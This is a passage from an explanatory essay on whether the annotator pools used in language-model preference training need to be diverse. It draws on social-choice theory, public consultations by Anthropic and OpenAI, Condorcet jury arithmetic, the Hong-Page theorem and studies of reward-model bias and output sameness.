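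Low distortion doesn't make a model pluralistic, though. In our two-answer example, Nash learning without a penalty would always give A, because A wins more than half of the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues describe a high average as necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population.

These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single mixture of coffees had an average rating 1.28 times what Nash learning achieved. The ratio fell to 1.08 with a method that could serve different mixtures to different groups. In our example, giving each group its own answer would raise the average from 1.6, the best any single answer can achieve, to 2.8.

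### What it helps to know about annotators

The bound D applies when each person makes one anonymous choice. Shirali and colleagues asked how much a developer could gain by knowing which choices came from the same person, or the same type of person, while still training one model for everyone.

Shirali and colleagues first argue that the model should aim for the average score. A person's choices reveal only the differences between their scores, so adding ten to all of them would change nothing a developer could observe. But it could change the result of a rule that favours whoever is worst off, because that rule compares the levels of different people's scores. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice. This argument is about what the data can support, and they accept that a policymaker might still want to give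 disadvantaged people more weight.

No method can reliably learn this average from anonymous choices, but linking just two choices by the same person helps, as a repeat test does, even if the two questions are different. Shirali and colleagues' method learns from such pairs, then estimates how much people's score gaps vary on each question. A correction to DPO uses this variation to bring the model closer to the average. The correction is approximate, and they tested it only in a small simulation.

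The most informative dataset would have a choice from every type of person on every pair. Shirali and colleagues found a version of DPO that is consistent with such data, meaning that, given enough comparisons, it reaches the model with the best average score. But it uses only the pairs on which every type agrees.

In our example, suppose one person from each group compares A and B, with the groups weighted equally. Both pick A 1.6% of the time and both pick B 11.7% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio between these figures is −2, which is the sum of the two groups' gaps, so their average is −1. The developer can therefore recover the correct average from the cases of agreement, but has to discard the other 87% of the data. Unanimity is even rarer with more types. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, no consistent loss of this direct kind can use the pairs on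 which people disagree.

They also tested the method on a Llama model with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The tuned model's ranking of two answers matched the average preference 72% of the time, compared with 67% for ordinary DPO. But they kept drawing simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed, so the better result required more annotation.

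A developer can avoid wasting data by training a separate reward model for each type of annotator, averaging their scores and using the averages to relabel the dataset. This takes more computing and storage. The developer also has to know what the types are, and evidence from Orlikowski and colleagues suggests that age, gender, race and education wouldn't reveal them reliably.

### When one averaged model is good enough

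A single model may be acceptable where little is at stake. Many of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues found were about length, format or taste. Someone who gets a longer answer than they wanted loses a few seconds and can ask for a shorter one. Shirali and colleagues add that one policy for everyone may be preferable where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Halpern and colleagues note that tailoring answers to each user can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

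A single answer can also cover several views. Suppose the developer adds to the original pair an answer, D, that sets out both the case for expanding car-free streets and the case for keeping car access. Group 1 scores it 1.5, slightly below A, and group 2 scores it 3, slightly below B. D beats A and B in about 60% of comparisons each and has the highest average score. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the tuned model gives D about 97% of the time. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers and tuning amplifies small leads, and both effects help here because D serves both groups well.

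This depends on annotators seeing an answer like D and liking it. Some decisions, such as whether to tell a particular joke, also have no such answer. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer one of two answers, and the other 10% find it deeply offensive. People choose the offensive answer 56% of the time, although its average score is lower. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the tuned model would give it 92% of the time.

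## Is a diverse pool a requirement of fairness?

An answer that deeply offends 10% of people can win because the other 90% slightly prefer it. Many would call that unfair to the 10%, whatever it does to the average score. The usual argument that fairness requires a diverse annotator pool has four steps:

1. A widely used model affects people who disagree about values.
2. Annotators' choices partly settle how the model treats those disagreements.
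3. People whom a decision affects in this way have a claim to be considered in it, or to be represented.
4. The annotator pool must therefore include them.

In the example, however, the 10% were already in the pool. Including them didn't protect them, so anyone making the argument needs to explain what including a group is supposed to achieve.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the best-known defence of the third step. Reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, which evidence and argument alone can't settle. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory couldn't prove it to everyone else, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel concludes that developers should look for a fair way to choose principles rather than for the correct morality.

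Gabriel describes three approaches developers could take. They could rely on principles that people with different outlooks already share, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could combine people's actual views through voting and discussion. Only the last approach needs a group of participants. A philosopher working alone could reason about what people would choose behind the veil, so Gabriel's argument doesn't by itself establish that annotators must be diverse.

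In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) come closer to the fourth step. They argue that input from a broader group would make a system fairer, its feedback more accurate and the public more willing to accept it. Accuracy concerns capability, but the other two reasons concern fairness.

### Equal service, equal say and legitimacy

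One version of the argument is about equal service, meaning that the model should work about as well for one group as for another. A developer can test this by asking people in each group to judge the model's answers. A diverse pool may help, as PRISM suggested when models chosen by groups of White people left non-White people worse off. But a narrow pool would be enough if its members could predict what everyone else wanted.

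Another version calls for equal say, meaning everyone affected should have the same influence over the model, or the same chance of being picked to influence it. This does restrict who can be in the pool. If a company recruited parents who cycle to school but no shopkeepers, the shopkeepers would have no say about car-free streets, even if the model served them well.

Giving every annotator an equal say doesn't guarantee that the model will serve every group equally well. In the earlier example, group 2 made up 40% of the pool and each member's choice counted the same as anyone else's, but the tuned model gave group 2's preferred answer only 19% of the time. Giving the group's choices extra weight would make the model serve it better, but its members would then have more than an equal say.

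Conitzer and colleagues discuss a related principle from voting theory called anonymity, under which two voters could swap ballots without changing the result, so no one's vote can have more weight than another's. They leave open whether anonymity should apply to AI, where a developer might want to give more weight to experienced annotators or less to people who had influenced one another.

A third version is about legitimacy, or whether the people who lose have a reason to accept the result. Gabriel points out that good principles can still lack legitimacy if nobody has endorsed them. Coyne adds that majority rule is easier to accept when there are many votes on different issues, because people who lose one vote may win another. A group that loses every time doesn't have this reason, and in ordinary preference training the losers don't learn that there was a vote.

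Equal service is about the model's answers, equal say is about who takes part, and legitimacy is about the whole procedure. A diverse pool is essential only for equal say, and only if annotators' choices decide something.

### Does a private company owe anyone a say?

A newspaper chooses its editorial line without polling its readers, and an AI company could claim the same freedom. This is partly why Coyne would leave style to developers, who have a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in free speech. Users who dislike a model's tone can often switch to another model.

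Conitzer and colleagues consider building separate AI systems for groups that disagree. They compare this to a dinner party that splits up instead of making everyone eat at the same restaurant. But separate systems can divide people unnecessarily, and some institutions need one system for everybody. People can also be affected by a model they didn't choose. If a government office used one to assess benefit claims, a claimant couldn't avoid it by choosing a different model.

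People should therefore have a stronger claim to a say over a model when it has more power and is harder to avoid. It would be hard to argue, for example, that the public has a right to vote on how cheerful a chatbot sounds. Gabriel similarly suggests that legitimacy may not matter for less powerful systems but may be needed for those that make decisions on a national or international scale.

One can also doubt the second step, because annotators don't decide very much. Companies write the policies, choose the questions and set the strength of tuning, while other models produce much of the training data. This limits what a diverse pool can achieve, but the public still has a claim to be represented. If a company's written policy determines how a model discusses abortion, that claim applies to the writing of the policy.

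### Which public counts?

A company could try to represent its users, the citizens of a country, or everyone its model affects. Conitzer and colleagues choose the last group, which they call the stakeholder population. They note that small children and non-human animals would need others to speak for them. Since nobody can ask all stakeholders, they suggest drawing a representative group, letting stakeholders elect representatives, or letting people delegate their vote to someone they trust.

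The choice of whom to include in the pool can change the result. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes a workshop at the University of California, Berkeley, on public feedback about AI. One speaker showed polling in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A pool of only users would leave out many of the people who object to AI most strongly.

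Dai is mainly interested in feedback for evaluating AI, but the same doubts apply to training. Usage records show how people behave in real situations but not what happened to them afterwards. Researchers can ask more detailed questions in studies and polls, but it is unclear whom the participants represent. Academic studies often pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. A third approach, letting anyone report a problem, would avoid recruiting people, but those with strong complaints would probably report most often.

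National samples have a different weakness. Gabriel gives three reasons for looking beyond a single country's principles: the local majority may support something oppressive, countries with decent principles can still come into conflict, and AI may be hard to divide along national borders. But a global sample would greatly reduce any one country's influence. A sample of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to the world's population would include only about 40 Americans, even if Americans made up a large share of the model's users.

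No definition of the public avoids all these problems, but elections also need rules about who may vote, and those rules are often disputed. The company's best reply is to state which public it consulted and claim no wider mandate. A sample of American adults could reasonably inform a model's default answers in the United States, but it would be a poor basis for deciding what the model tells people in Kenya about family life.

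### Views that deny other people's equality

A representative sample will include some people who think others deserve fewer rights. Gabriel asks whether an AI system that learns from human behaviour should exclude people who are "sociopathic" or "fundamentalists", but does not say how to identify them.

Under the fairness argument, people have a claim to be represented because they are free and equal, so they can't use that claim to demand that a model treat someone else as inferior. This is a reason to limit what the pool can decide, not to remove people from it. Someone with hateful views about one minority may still have useful opinions about medical advice or car-free streets.

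Human rights are a plausible limit because people from many traditions accept them for different reasons. Gabriel warns, however, that the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid certain ways of treating people. They would rule out helping with an assault but wouldn't settle whether to tell a rude joke. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people agree on them.

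Someone must also apply the limit, and a company can easily mistake an unpopular opinion for an unacceptable one. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and that we may be making similar errors. A filter based on today's opinions could therefore remove someone who recognizes one of those errors. Conitzer and colleagues similarly worry that a developer could get rid of inconvenient views under the guise of "correcting" people's feedback. Publishing the limits in advance, along with the judgments removed under them, would at least let outsiders check how the company applies them.

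Excluding a few extremists would often make little difference. If 5% of a pool wants a model to mock a minority, the other 95% can outvote them. But if most of the pool wants it, a representative sample will reproduce the prejudice and tuning may amplify it, so the minority needs a rule that the majority can't override.

### Can one person represent a group?

Companies often describe a pool's diversity by counting the members who are women, Black or over 55. But Orlikowski and colleagues found that these categories do little to predict how one person will judge a text. A 60-year-old woman in the pool was not chosen by other older women to represent them and may disagree with most of them.

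There is still a good reason to include her. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue that gender, class and ethnicity shape people's experience and therefore what they notice, and that people in marginalised groups sometimes see problems others miss. This makes it more likely that somebody in the group will notice a particular harm, but it doesn't mean everyone will.

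A large enough sample can represent a group even though no individual in it does. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population and 30% of its members hold some view. A representative pool of 40 people would include two members of the group, and there is a 49% chance that neither would hold the view. A pool of 1,000 would include 50 members, and the chance of missing the view would be almost zero.

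Even a large proportional sample may contain too few members of a very small group. Recruiting extra members gives the group a better chance of being heard, but it also gives them more than a proportional share of the votes unless the developer reduces the weight of their votes.

Elections would answer the objection more directly. An elected representative speaks for others because they chose that person, whether or not they are alike. Elections would be expensive, though, and people might not bother to vote for someone who compares chatbot answers.

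### Is paid rating a say at all?

It would be odd to call annotators' job a form of political representation. They usually don't choose the questions, write the instructions or decide how the company combines their answers, and they may not know which model they are training. The company can also dismiss them or discard their work.

Annotators lack authority in Coyne's sense because no company has agreed to be bound by their choices. Being paid isn't the problem, since legislators and jurors are paid too. Annotators could still have authority while working for the company. Coyne points out that governments create independent agencies and sometimes submit to their supervision, and an AI company could do the same with a panel of paid annotators.

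A more modest defence is that someone's judgments will shape the model, so those judgments should at least come from a wide range of people. This is a good reason not to recruit only one kind of person. Recruiting more widely might reduce unfairness, as hiring a more varied staff might, without making the annotators representatives of the public.

### Asking the public about principles

A company could give people more control over a model by asking them what rules it should follow. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than thousands of choices by annotators. Someone who objects to a rule can point to it and propose a different one.

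Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe in full the trial with Anthropic mentioned earlier, in which American adults chose the principles. They matched the 1,002 participants to the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not race, because the survey company didn't track it. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. People who might be affected by AI but knew nothing about it therefore had no say.

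Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting examples. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and anything hateful, irrelevant or unclear. For example, they rejected as irrelevant a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. They had set the criteria beforehand and later published the anonymised data, but they still decided which statements other participants would vote on.

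A program divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one almost twice as large as the other. The researchers then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

They accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic already used. This put the cutoff at about 0.72. A statement supported by 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one would have about 85% support overall but score only 0.59, so it would fail. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and pass.

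*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls this a kind of majority rule, but it is stricter, because a statement could pass only if at least 72% of each group agreed. Either group could therefore block a statement, but smaller minorities had much less protection. If 50 people in the larger group rejected a statement and everyone else accepted it, the score would still be about 0.93.

The rule also favoured uncontroversial principles. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and suggested that public participation might overcome partisan divides. They acknowledge, however, that people who agree a model should be unbiased can still disagree about which of two answers is biased. Gabriel noted the same problem with published codes of AI ethics, many of which endorse "fairness" but differ on what it requires.

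About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both used the same human feedback on helpfulness, so the experiment varied who wrote the principles but kept the same annotators.

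The two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked with both noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

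On political questions, however, the public's model matched Americans' opinions slightly less well, scoring two to three percentage points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to take a side, probably because the public had asked for impartiality. If so, following people's wishes about how a model should behave made it less likely to repeat their opinions. A company that wants to give the public an equal say must decide whether it is trying to represent those wishes or those opinions.

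### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI's exercise concerned its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, but didn't vote on the rules directly. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the existing Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time and disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is weaker support for the written rules than it seems, because the model had already learned from human preferences and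 may have relied on them where the rules were vague.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants' choices. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, which a model checked against people's explanations. The researcher noticed some points the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted a model to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent.

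Company staff then decided what to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rules on political content for a broad audience, declined to allow tailored political content and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. There may be good reasons to overrule participants here. Someone judging one political message might not consider what would happen if people used a model to produce millions of them. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it acknowledged that such a heavily automated process might not be legitimate enough.

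Like Huang and colleagues, OpenAI looked mainly for preferences that participants shared. It left participants' disagreements for future work, although those disagreements are the reason to ask whose values a model should follow.

Both exercises also surveyed people only once, and their views may change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people whose personal AI assistants both learned their values and influenced them. Assistants that adapted too little could hold people to old values after circumstances had changed. The simulation doesn't cover public consultations, but a constitution based on a single survey could also become outdated, so the public would need a way to revise it.

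Neither exercise had become binding by 2026, at least in the form its organisers described. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* still treated Collective Constitutional AI as a step towards more democratic methods, but the original experiment didn't commit Anthropic to using the public's principles. OpenAI was more explicit about who decides. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company was still investing in collective alignment, and anyone at OpenAI could propose changes to the Spec, with staff from across the company approving the final version. In Coyne's terms, the public provided evidence about its preferences while the company kept the authority to decide.

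## Is a diverse pool a requirement of capability?

A company that sees no reason to give the public a say might still want a diverse annotator pool if it made the model better. The usual argument is that people with different backgrounds make different mistakes, so a varied pool will catch more of them. How far this holds depends on whether "better" means answering more questions correctly when there is a right answer, predicting more accurately what users outside the pool want, or producing a wider range of good answers.

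### Different people, different mistakes

If the model answers the earlier request for a date-sorting function with code that reads 03/04/2026 as March 4, American programmers would probably see nothing wrong with it, and it would pass the tests they wrote. A programmer in France would soon notice that it puts 3 April in the wrong place. A hundred more Americans would add little, because they would all read the date the same way. Whether the function works on French records is a question of fact, so this reason for asking someone French doesn't depend on any claim about fairness.

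González Barman and colleagues draw on the philosophy of science to make this argument. They write that a blind spot in one point of view often becomes apparent only by contrast with another. In primatology, for example, researchers explained social hierarchies mainly by what males did, and recognized the active role of females only when more women entered the field. González Barman and colleagues conclude that individual annotators needn't be balanced. A developer could ask conservatives to judge as conservatives and liberals as liberals, and let their judgments pull the model in different directions.

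Many researchers assume that disagreement matters only for subjective questions. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, reject this. Medical specialists disagree about how to label clinical data, and finding a model's security weaknesses takes people who know the technology, the likely attackers and the setting. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe two ways in which diversity can help with such work:

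- **Different knowledge.** People bring different facts and methods to the task, so their errors are less likely to coincide.
- **Better discussion.** Members of a uniform group tend to assume that the others know what they know, and they feel more pressure to agree. Members of a mixed group expect disagreement, so they prepare better and share more.

Most annotation misses the second benefit because annotators work alone and never see one another's reasons. Fazelpour and Fleisher imagine an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in a model's answer because she knows of other datasets that somebody could combine with it. If her colleagues miss the risk, they outvote her, even though only she knew the relevant fact. They might have changed their minds if she could have explained it. A developer can therefore recruit people for their different knowledge and then lose that knowledge by counting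 votes. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest collecting reasons along with judgments and showing some annotators the opposing view, which takes longer than just choosing the better answer.

Fazelpour and Fleisher also warn against treating demographics as a substitute for knowledge. They draw on feminist philosophy, in which a "standpoint" is an understanding of oppression that people achieve by reflecting on it and resisting it together. Members of an oppressed group are more likely to have this understanding, but not all do, and outsiders can acquire it. A developer who wants help recognising hate speech might therefore do better to work with community organisations than to fill a demographic quota. For routine tasks, Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that social differences may have little effect on people's skills.

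### What a majority vote can fix

The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, worked out when a vote is more reliable than the people voting. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and five annotators vote. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

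If five annotators are each right 70% of the time but make their errors on the same questions, the majority is also right 70% of the time, and the developer gains no accuracy by paying for more than one. If each annotator is right 45% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 41% of the time, which is worse than a single annotator.

| Annotators | One | Majority of five | Majority of 25 |
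|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, independent errors | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Right 70% of the time, identical errors | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Right 45% of the time, independent errors | 45% | 41% | 31% |

Diversity helps by making errors independent, but it can't replace competence. One expert who is right 90% of the time beats the five independent annotators in the first row, and it would take nine of them to match the expert. Experts benefit from independence too: five such experts would be right 99% of the time as a group if their errors were independent, but only 90% if their errors were identical.

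Developers often collect only one judgment per preference pair, so there is no majority vote. Training still has an effect similar to voting, because the reward model learns from many similar pairs and tuning then amplifies the majority preference. With β = 0.1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the tuned model gives the right answer 99.98% of the time if 70% of choices are right, but only 12% if 45% are. Random label noise mostly averages out, unlike an error that everyone makes.

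Recruiting across demographic groups makes errors more independent only if the errors differ between those groups. Untrained people from every continent may accept the same plausible but faulty proof. González Barman and colleagues worry that annotators prefer a short, simple answer to a scientifically adequate one, and that they mark down a model for admitting ignorance, which teaches it to invent an answer. If most people share these tastes, recruiting from more countries won't remove them.

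### Does diversity trump ability?

A much bolder claim comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They used a theorem and a computer simulation to argue that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individual performers. The theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions to a problem, one of which is the best. A "problem solver" is a rule that takes any solution and returns another, or the same one. The main conditions are these:

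1. All solvers value the solutions in the same way, and no two solutions have the same value.
2. No solver ever makes a solution worse, and using the same solver twice achieves no more than using it once.
3. Every solver sometimes fails to reach the best solution, and one solver does better on average than all the others.
4. Whenever a solution isn't the best one, somebody in the pool can improve it.
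5. Solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can make an improvement.
6. Each solver is available in unlimited identical copies.

Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a team drawn at random does better than an equally large team of the best performers from a larger random draw.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each row of the table gives a starting point, and each column shows where a solver goes from there.

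| Start | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | a | b |
| b | b | c | b |
| c | d | c | c |
| d | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best individual, with an average result of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for each of the others. But it gets stuck at b, as would any number of copies of it. Adding a different solver improves the team only if it can make progress where the others can't. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and solver 1 can then move from c to d, so the two together always find the best solution. Solver 3 also differs from solver 1, but adding it to solver 1 doesn't help because it gets stuck at b too.

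In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson (2014) argues that the theorem is trivial. As published it was also false, because it left out the condition that no two solutions have the same value. To show how the corrected proof works, Thompson assigns six solvers to the faces of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six solvers, which always finds the best solution. The fifty best performers from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, which sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares one solver with a team that contains that solver and all the others. It can't guide hiring, because employers can't choose from many copies of each applicant.

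In Hong and Page's simulation, ten randomly chosen solvers outperformed the ten best from a pool of 6,840. Thompson reproduced the result but found that teams chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median random team. Thompson concluded that the random teams won because of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but credits Thompson with showing how much the result depends on randomness. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when. Evidence from people is also mixed. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, an earlier study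 found that diversity beat ability when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people solved an abstract statistical problem.

Whoever is right about the theorem, it has little bearing on annotation. Annotators usually judge answers alone, so they can't improve on one another's work. They also differ in what they value, which violates the theorem's first condition and is a large part of the reason for recruiting a diverse pool. González Barman and colleagues mention the theorem and its critics only in a footnote, and their argument about blind spots doesn't depend on it.

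### Correct answers: experts and automatic checks

Mathematics and programming provide the clearest case against requiring a diverse pool. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2026) sorts requests by how verifiable their answers are. "How many divisors does 196 have?" has one correct answer, nine, which a program can check. A program can also check much code by running it against tests. A developer can reward the model for passing these checks without asking any annotators, and a wrong answer fails however many people find it convincing. Human judgment still enters through the people who write the problems and tests, and a French programmer could catch the error about dates at that stage.

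Other requests are only partly verifiable. Jain and colleagues' examples include explaining why Isaac Newton is famous and designing a comfortable room that uses little energy. For these, developers rely on people who know the subject. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an Nvidia dataset that extends HelpSteer2 to science, programming and several languages. Reward models trained on it achieved the best results at the time on RM-Bench, a standard test of reward models. The paper argues that specialists' judgments remain valuable, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists although they had the strongest models. But it doesn't compare specialists with a varied crowd on the same tasks, so its results don't show how much expertise or variety contributed.

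A varied group of annotators can also make a reward model worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that in early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs reflecting opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. If half the annotators rewarded detail, half rewarded brevity, and both groups liked bullet points, the preferences about length would cancel out and the model might learn mainly to favour bullet points. Stating which preference each pair reflected helped the researchers avoid this problem. The problem seems to come from combining different standards without recording them, so a developer could keep the varied annotators and change the instructions.

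González Barman and colleagues, who favour diversity, acknowledge that accuracy may suffer if annotators lack expertise. They cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. They ask whether feedback from a more varied user base might have such effects, but have no evidence that it caused this drop. They propose, among other things, giving annotators more weight on subjects they know about, which would keep the pool broad.

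Judging correctness requires competent annotators. Variety is worth adding among people who are already competent, especially on complicated questions, where specialists with the same training could miss the same errors. The variety that matters is in what they know, so a doctor's specialty may be more useful than the doctor's age or ethnicity.

### Predicting what other users want

Competent annotators are not enough when the developer wants to know what people like, because forty excellent judges with similar tastes could all misjudge what the rest of the world prefers.

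Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested how well nine public reward models predicted the preferences of different groups in PRISM. For every two answers that a participant had rated, they checked whether the reward model ranked the answers in the same order as the participant. A model's agreement with a group is the share of these pairs from the group's members that it ranked in the same order. For each model, they then subtracted the lowest group's agreement from the highest group's. The table gives the smallest and largest gaps across the nine models, in percentage points.

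| Attribute | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |

The measure exaggerates the large gaps for religion because it compares only the two most extreme groups. Some religious groups in PRISM are so small that chance alone could produce a large gap. For one model, a gap of 10.1 points between religious groups was not statistically significant. The gaps for English proficiency were significant for only four of the nine models. Li and colleagues' significance test also treats comparisons as independent, although each person supplied many of them, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are.

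Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise because annotators are unevenly spread around the world, but the researchers had no records of who annotated the training data. Members of some groups may instead have asked harder questions or rated answers less consistently, which would lower their agreement with any model. The training data does seem to matter. Two reward models built on the same base model but trained on different preference data had gaps of 14.9 and 9.9 points for religion. For education the order was reversed, with gaps of 3.5 and 5.5 points. Neither result shows that a more diverse pool would have made the predictions more even across groups.

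In another test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group and scored its answers with a reward model. Answers written as a non-religious person scored higher on average than those written as a member of any religion. This may reflect bias in the reward model, but GPT-4o could also have written worse answers when imitating believers.

They then retrained two reward models to give more equal scores to answers written for different groups. The average gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other, but both models did worse on every part of a standard benchmark. The larger model's reasoning score, for example, fell from 94.5 to 86.1. These declines came from forcing scores together, not from recruiting more varied annotators, since the researchers recruited none. Taken to its limit, the method would give every answer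 the same score, so the scores could no longer be used to rank answers.

Even a representative pool may not improve predictions much if the reward model gives each answer a single score. In the earlier two-group example, group 1 picks answer A 88% of the time and group 2 picks B 98% of the time. A model trained only on group 1 would predict that everyone prefers A, which is right 53.6% of the time if 60% of users belong to group 1. Retraining on a pool with the same 60–40 mix doesn't change that prediction, because A is still ahead overall. It does make the predicted probability of A more accurate, lowering it from 88% to 54%, so the developer can at least see that users are divided. A model that also received each user's group as input would be right 92% of the time.

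Annotators could also estimate what users want instead of giving their own preferences. For numerical estimates, the "diversity prediction theorem" describes how much variety helps:

(error of the average estimate)² = average squared error of individuals − variance of their estimates.

Suppose users would rate an answer 70 and two annotators guess 60 and 80. Their average is exactly right, because the individuals' average squared error and the variance are both 100. If the first annotator had guessed 50, the variance would have risen to 225 but the average squared error to 250, and the average guess would have been five points too low. Romaniega points out that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles. If every estimate is accurate, the average must be too, but varied estimates can have a badly wrong average.

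A narrow pool is clearly not enough when a model has to work in many languages. An annotator who doesn't know Swahili can only guess which of two Swahili answers is better. Even a good translation may hide a mistake, since the English word "uncle" can correspond to several words in another language. Yet according to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, only one earlier public preference dataset for general use, Open Assistant, was multilingual. It is hard to find direct evidence of how much a model improves when speakers of less-served languages judge its answers. The gaps Li and colleagues found for English proficiency don't measure this, because everyone in PRISM was using English.

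Of the three kinds of capability, predicting users' preferences gives the best reason for a broad pool. But the pool has to resemble the users, which is different from maximizing diversity. A model for Brazilian nurses would benefit more from a wide range of Brazilian nurses as annotators than from a sample of the world's population.

### The range of good answers

A model can also fall short by giving everyone nearly the same answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 real requests that have many good answers. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings meant to encourage variety. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to randomly chosen requests. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and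 0.82. The models' 1,250 metaphors about time formed two main clusters, a larger one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 people's judgments on each of several hundred answers and pairs of answers. Reward models' scores matched the average ratings less well when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. The researchers argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, which pushes language models towards one of them. Even if a reward model scored one of two equally popular metaphors only 0.3 points higher, tuning with β = 0.1 would make that metaphor 20 times as common as the other, assuming both were equally common before.

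The weaker match is partly statistical. When the answers have similar average ratings, there is less variation for a reward model to predict, so even a good model's scores will correlate less with them. Disagreement also makes the averages less certain. If 25 people's ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average has a standard error of about 0.28 points, which can easily hide a small difference between two answers.

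A more diverse pool might preserve variety by making majorities smaller. If 70% of a narrow pool prefers the river metaphor to the weaver, tuning could almost eliminate the weaver. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a 52–48 split in a broader pool would give the river only a 69% share. But this works only if the broader pool is closely divided, and a broad pool could also agree that the river is better. The candidate responses must also include something other than rivers.

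Jiang and colleagues did not establish what causes the sameness. It could come from the pretraining text, from the preference stage, or from companies training on one another's models. Because models from different companies are similar, a single unusual annotator pool is unlikely to be the cause, though the companies may have recruited similar people.

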